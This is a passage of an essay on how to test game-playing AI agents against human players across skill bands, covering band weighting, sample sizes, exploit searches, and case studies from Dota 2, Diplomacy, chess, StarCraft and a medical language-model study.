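A reasonable procedure starts with a description of the expected players. The developer divides them into rating bands, recruits people from every band, and gives everyone the same number of attempts. The published results include the score in each band with its uncertainty, an average weighted by each band's share of the expected players, and the score in the worst band. A separate group gets time and encouragement to look for exploits.

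A band's share of the players can differ from its share of the games played. Suppose half the people who buy a game are beginners who play once a week, and the rest play nine times a week. Beginners account for one game in ten. Weighting bands by games played predicts the agent's overall win rate, but weighting them by people is better if the aim is to give as many buyers as possible a good opponent.

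Sorting players into skill bands requires a skill rating or a substitute, such as hours of experience or performance in a solo practice round. Both substitutes work for newcomers who have no rating yet. The developer should set the boundaries between bands before seeing any results, because it is easy to find boundaries afterwards that make an agent look better than it is.

### An example with Dota 2 ratings

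According to OpenAI, 15% of Dota 2 players in 2017 had ratings below 1,500, 58% were below 3,000 and 99.99% were below 7,500. These three ratings divide players into four bands. The win rates in the table are invented.

| Rating band | Share of players | Agent A's win rate | Agent B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,500 | 15% | 70% | 98% |
| 1,500–3,000 | 43% | 85% | 97% |
| 3,000–7,500 | 41.99% | 95% | 92% |
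| Above 7,500 | 0.01% | 90% | 60% |

To get A's average across all players, we multiply each win rate by the band's share and add the results:

0.15 × 70 + 0.43 × 85 + 0.4199 × 95 + 0.0001 × 90 ≈ 87%

The same calculation gives B about 95%.

Someone who tests only against the best players would choose A, by 90% to 60%, even though B does better across the whole range, by 95% to 87%. Four of the six professionals who played OpenAI's one-on-one agent in August 2017 were in the top band, so a test with those six would probably have favoured A.

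A is still the right choice for some purposes. If we increase the top band's share and keep the other bands in the same proportion to each other, A overtakes B once players above 7,500 make up about 21% of the total. A training program for professional teams might have that many top players, but a game for the general public would not.

Advocates of searching for weaknesses wouldn't choose either agent yet, because the table covers normal play by people, and either agent could have a flaw like the one in KataGo that nobody found for years.

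Comparing the agents by their worst bands makes A look safer, but the result depends on how the developer divided the players. A's worst result is 70%, in a band that contains 15% of players. B's is 60%, in a band that contains one player in 10,000. If the developer had merged the top two bands, B's worst result would have been 92%. Comparing worst bands makes sense only if every band is large enough to matter. The developer could require each band to contain at least 5% of the expected players, with an exception for a small group that is important for another reason, such as professionals whose games thousands of people watch.

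The weighted average is the right summary for choosing between two versions of an agent when the developer knows roughly who will play. The result in the worst band is better when the audience is uncertain, or when doing badly with any one group would be unacceptable. A cooperative agent that is useless to beginners might have a good average and still drive away new players. A claim that an agent is superhuman depends on its result in the top band.

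### How many people and how many games

A random sample of 1,000 Dota 2 players would probably contain nobody rated above 7,500. It is more efficient to recruit similar numbers from each rating band, then weight each band's results by its true share of players when calculating the average.

If an agent's true win rate in a band is p, and it plays n independent games there, the standard error of the measured win rate is

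√(p(1 − p)/n)

With a true rate of 50% and 100 games, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the measured rate will be within 10 points of the true one about 95% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many games.

Suppose each agent in the Dota example plays 100 games in each band. B's overall lead of 8 points would then have a standard error of about 2.4 points, which is small enough to choose B with confidence. The top band hardly affects the overall average, so a developer who cares only about that average could skip testing in the top band.

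The worst band takes more games to measure because the lowest of several noisy results tends to make the agent look weaker than it is. Suppose an agent's true win rate is 90% in all four bands, and the developer plays 25 games in each. The lowest of the four measured rates will average about 84%.

These calculations assume that games are independent, but one person's games tend to have similar results. In an extreme case, ten people play ten games each, and five of them win every game while the other five lose every game. The 100 games then give no more information than one game from each person would, and the standard error is about 16 percentage points instead of 5.

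Real players fall somewhere in between. If everyone plays m games, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two games by the same person, then n games are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten games each and a correlation of 0.2, 100 games are worth about 36, and the standard error is 8.4 points. A hundred people who play one game each would give a more precise result than ten people who play ten.

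*RuleSmith* (2026), a paper on using language models to balance games, includes a small test with people. Each participant played 40 games in random order against two agents, one built on a larger model than the other, without knowing which agent they were facing. The humans won 55 of 60 games against the smaller agent and 48 of 60 against the larger. The paper gives a 95% interval of 68% to 88% for the human win rate against the larger agent, calculated as if all 60 games were independent.

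The totals imply that only three people took part. Each won 16 of 20 games against the larger agent, so there is no sign that they differed from one another. But three people are too few to show how much people in general differ, so although the interval is a fair guide to how these three would do in more games, it is a poor guide to how a fourth person would do.

Sokota and colleagues describe a similar problem with their 20-game Stratego match against Pim Niemeijer. They report that, under a standard test, the chance of a result this one-sided between equal players would be less than 3 in 10,000, but warn that the games were far from independent because Niemeijer could adapt.

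They also tested an agent for Barrage Stratego, a shorter version of the game, in four 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. The agent won every series. Two hundred games are plenty to compare it with those three players, but they provide little information about how it would do against anyone else.

Fixing the number of games per person in advance keeps the bands comparable, since people who play more get more chances to win and more practice. If everyone plays five games, the developer can compare first and fifth games to see whether players in any band are learning to beat the agent.

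### Keeping the search for exploits separate

People who are trying to break an agent play differently from people who are just playing. If the developer pools the two groups' games, the win rate will depend on how many people were in each group.

The developer would do better to run the test by rating band first, with people who have never seen the agent. The developer could then invite some of them back for a longer session, show them records of the agent's games, and offer a prize for a repeatable way to beat it. These people should come from every band, since finding an exploit may take patience or imagination more than skill.

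Once someone finds an exploit, the developer can explain it to people in the lowest skill band and count how often they win with it. This would show whether the exploit is the dangerous kind, which takes little skill to use.

### A Diplomacy tournament with beginners and experts

Real tests rarely follow the whole procedure. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues came closer than most in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). They recruited 62 players, ranging from beginners to experts, through Diplomacy mailing lists and the website webdiplomacy.net. The tournament had 200 games, each with six people and one agent, and used the version of Diplomacy in which players communicate only through their moves.

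The players knew that every game included an agent, but not which player it was. In Diplomacy, people who recognize a program may gang up on it, if only because that makes it easy to decide whom to attack. Bakhtin and colleagues also paid the players by the hour rather than by score, to give them less reason to collude.

Four agents played 50 games each. Two were versions of a new agent called Diplodocus, which learned by self-play with a penalty for straying from human-like play. The third, BRBot, learned a best response to a model that imitates people. The fourth, DORA, learned by self-play without any human games.

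The table shows the agents' average scores, with one standard error, and their ranks by Elo rating among the 43 participants (39 people and four agents) who played at least five games.

| Agent | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Diplodocus-High's lead over DORA is 14 points with a standard error of 5, so it is unlikely to be luck. Its lead over BRBot is 4 points with a standard error of almost 6, so it could easily be luck. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot or prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people. Two people had higher average scores than either version of Diplodocus, but one played two games and the other only one.

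DORA's result shows how much the choice of test players matters. The same training method had produced a superhuman agent for a two-player version of Diplomacy, and DORA does very well with copies of itself. But in games with six people, it scored slightly less than the 14.3% that an average player gets. One expert who reviewed its games thought it misjudged people's likely moves, for example by repeatedly playing as if a neighbour would not attack.

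The players' skill varied widely, but Bakhtin and colleagues report only overall results for each agent, which could hide a weakness against beginners or experts. The Elo ratings could also hide such a weakness, even though they adjust for opponents' strength.

One way to get results by skill in a seven-player game is to sort the games by the average rating of the six people. However, fifty games per agent would be too few to detect small differences between groups. With three equal groups, each group's standard error would be about 7 points, and two groups would have to differ by about 20 points for the difference to be clear.

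Some people also affected the results much more than others. Two players filled 108 of the 1,200 places for people in the 200 games, while 23 of the 62 people played fewer than five games. A limit of 20 games per person would have made the results more representative, but would also have required more recruits.

Three experts also judged games by all four agents without knowing which agent was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, but one expert called Diplodocus-Low very weak, while the other two considered it exceptional or very strong. They saw different games, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, a developer who asked only one expert could have misjudged the agent.

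### Crowdworkers and online ladders

Diplomacy mailing lists attract people who already like Diplomacy. Most developers will recruit test players from a website that pays people for small tasks or from the game's own ladder, and each source leaves some people out.

Crowdworkers are a good source of newcomers. Many have never played the game, and researchers can give them all the same tutorial. But they play to earn money, so they may hurry or play carelessly, and they seldom stay long enough to become good. They also finish games they would have quit if they weren't being paid, so a paid test can't show whether people would choose to play the agent again.

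A ladder provides ratings and many experienced players who want to win. But it has few complete beginners, and the people who choose to play a known program may be unusually curious about AI. They can also play as often as they like, so a few enthusiasts may account for many of the games, as happened with the Generals.io agent.

In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested the chess program Allie on the Lichess ladder. They collected 7,483 games in which 2,412 people played four versions of Allie and one other program. These people's ratings ranged from about 1,000 to 2,600, a far better spread than a match against a grandmaster would provide. Each person played about three games on average, and no small group could dominate the results.

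All the players knew Allie was a program, which may have influenced their opinions of it. Many complained that it blundered late in the game. But Allie predicted human moves most accurately in the last few turns, so its late blunders may have been much like those people make. Zhang and colleagues suggest a further test in which players don't know whether their opponent is a program or a person of similar strength.

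A developer could combine both sources, with crowdworkers in the lowest band and ladder players in the others. But a difference between bands might then come from motivation rather than skill. To check, the developer could recruit people of similar skill from both sources and see whether the agent does equally well with each group.

Quitting can distort results from either source. If beginners quit when they are losing badly and the developer discards unfinished games, players in the lowest band will seem to have done better than they did. Counting every unfinished game as a win for the agent, as OpenAI did in its public trial, may make players seem to have done worse than they did. It is safer to report how many people in each band started and how many finished.

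### Wins, close games and help

An agent can beat beginners so easily that they stop playing, so the developer has to decide what counts as success with weaker players before comparing agents. People's opinions of the agents are also worth collecting, because human ratings of StarCraft bots were almost unrelated to the bots' tournament results.

Zhang and colleagues wanted Allie to win half its games against players at every level. Allie predicts a person's next move from both players' ratings and the moves so far. It also predicts how long the person would think before moving. Its best version searches further ahead in positions where it predicts the person would think longer.

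They grouped opponents into bands of 200 points. For each band, they calculated the program's error as the difference between the rating its results corresponded to and the opponents' average rating. The table shows each program's average and largest errors, then the strength at which it played against weak and strong opponents.

| Program | Average error | Largest error | Strength against players rated 1,100 | Strength against players rated 2,500 |
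|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (version closest to the opponent's rating) | 146 | 336 | 1,251 | 2,138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 351 | 1,134 | 2,136 |
| Allie with fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1,180 | 2,318 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1,196 | 2,528 |

Adaptive search has the smallest average error and the smallest maximum error. But against players rated 1,100, Allie without search came closer to an even match. By the Elo formula, its strength of 1,134 means it would score about 55% against them, while adaptive search, at 1,196, would score about 63%. A developer who wants an opponent for weak players might therefore prefer Allie without search, even though it is much too weak for experts.

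This difference may be due to chance. If the games were spread evenly over the five programs and eight bands, each program would have played about 190 games in each band. A gap of 9 percentage points would then be less than two standard errors. A developer should run more games in that band before choosing the simpler version.

Allie needs its opponent's rating. *Minibal* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026) proposes a way to keep games close without any information about the opponent. An ordinary program picks the move with the highest estimated value. Minibal+, the better of the paper's methods, picks the move with the smallest positive value, to stay only just ahead. If every move has a negative value, it picks the least bad one.

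For example, suppose a program values its three possible moves at +5, +2 and −1, where positive numbers mean it is ahead. An ordinary program plays the first and Minibal+ plays the second. Another version chooses the move with the value closest to zero, so it plays the third. That version lost about 69% of its games because it kept choosing moves that left it slightly behind.

Cohen-Solal and Cazenave tested these methods in seven board games, including chess, by having strongly trained programs play weaker ones. The ordinary method won about 95% of games. Minibal+ won 21%, drew 54% and lost 24%, so its results were close to even on average.

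An average near zero doesn't guarantee close games, because an agent could get it by winning half its games easily and losing the other half badly. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave therefore also looked at how far ahead the winner was at the end, for example in the value of the remaining pieces. Minibal+ also averaged close to zero on that measure, but this average could hide lopsided games in the same way.

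Games were harder to balance against a much weaker program. The ordinary method won all or nearly all of them, and Minibal+'s win rate was still 38 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave found that giving Minibal+ less time to think could make these games even. But someone has to notice the imbalance first, so a method meant for unknown opponents then needs some information about them.

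No people played against Minibal+, and its weak opponents were programs, whose mistakes may differ from a beginner's. The claim that closer games will keep people interested is plausible but untested here. People may resent an opponent that passes up an obvious win. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave suggest making the program take any win it can prove, which raised its average result from −3 to +10 on a scale from −100 to 100. Researchers who test the program with people should count wins and also ask the players whether they thought it was trying.

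Gran Turismo Sophy's difficulty levels are a simpler way to get closer contests, since players can choose how strong their opponent is. The natural measure of how well this works is how many people at each level finish a race and start another.

An agent may also be meant to help a weaker player. In *Adaptive Command*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant for the strategy game StarCraft II. The player discusses strategy with a language model by voice, and a set of hand-written rules carries out the agreed plan. The player can still control units directly.

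Participants played against the game's built-in AI on a very hard setting, with and without the assistant. The table shows their win rates and how helpful they found the assistant on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Group | Win rate without assistant | Win rate with assistant | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices (under 50 hours of play) | 0% | 42% | 4.7 |
| Intermediate players | 58% | 75% | 4.2 |
| Experts | 100% | 100% | 3.1 |

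The experts were already winning every game, so their win rate could not improve. Testing them against a stronger opponent might have shown whether the assistant helped or hindered them.

The percentages come from a small number of games. Only 12 people took part, four in each group, and each played three games with the assistant and three without. The novices won none of their 12 games without the assistant and five of 12 with it, while the intermediate players went from seven wins to nine. The intermediate players' two extra wins could easily be luck. The novices' five wins are stronger evidence, but they came from at most four people.

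It is also unclear what the novices gained. Ma and colleagues call the assistant a tool for developing skill, but its rules play part of the game, so a novice may win without learning much. They could have measured learning by having the novices play again afterwards without the assistant. They could also have had the assistant play alone to see how much the novices contributed. The high helpfulness scores are an encouraging sign that novices enjoy the game more with help, but four people are too few to be sure.

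### Medical advice from language models

The gap between an expert test and ordinary use can also be large outside games. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether language models help people decide what to do about medical symptoms.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache. For each scenario, they agreed on the best of five responses, which ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might be relevant. Bean and colleagues then recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific and gave each person one or two scenarios.

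Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search. The researchers selected participants so that each group resembled the national population, and collected 600 responses per group. They published their plan for the study with people before running it.

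When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the best response in less than 44.2%. The control group was significantly better than the people using the models at naming a condition and about as good at choosing a response.

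Much of the information was lost in conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the person's first message left out important details in 16. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, depending on the model, but people often left it out of their final answers. A model that receives a complete description from a doctor is like a cooperative agent playing with an expert partner, but most members of the public don't know which symptoms are worth mentioning.

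Neither of the tests without human participants predicted these failures. The models did well on questions from medical licensing exams, but in several cases they scored over 80% on questions about a topic where people using them were right less than 20% of the time. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models acting as patients, the medical equivalent of human proxies. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in about 61% of cases, far more often than people did, and the scenarios they found hard weren't reliably the ones people found hard.

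Dropouts are unlikely to explain the results, because the 101 people who left after the first survey were spread fairly evenly over the four groups. A more important limitation is that participants were acting out a scenario. Someone who is actually ill knows her own symptoms better, but may also be frightened or in pain.

The study also used models available in 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but don't know whether the people using them will do better too. A newer model might get the missing details from its users by asking better questions. A higher exam score would not show whether it does, so researchers would have to repeat the study with members of the public.
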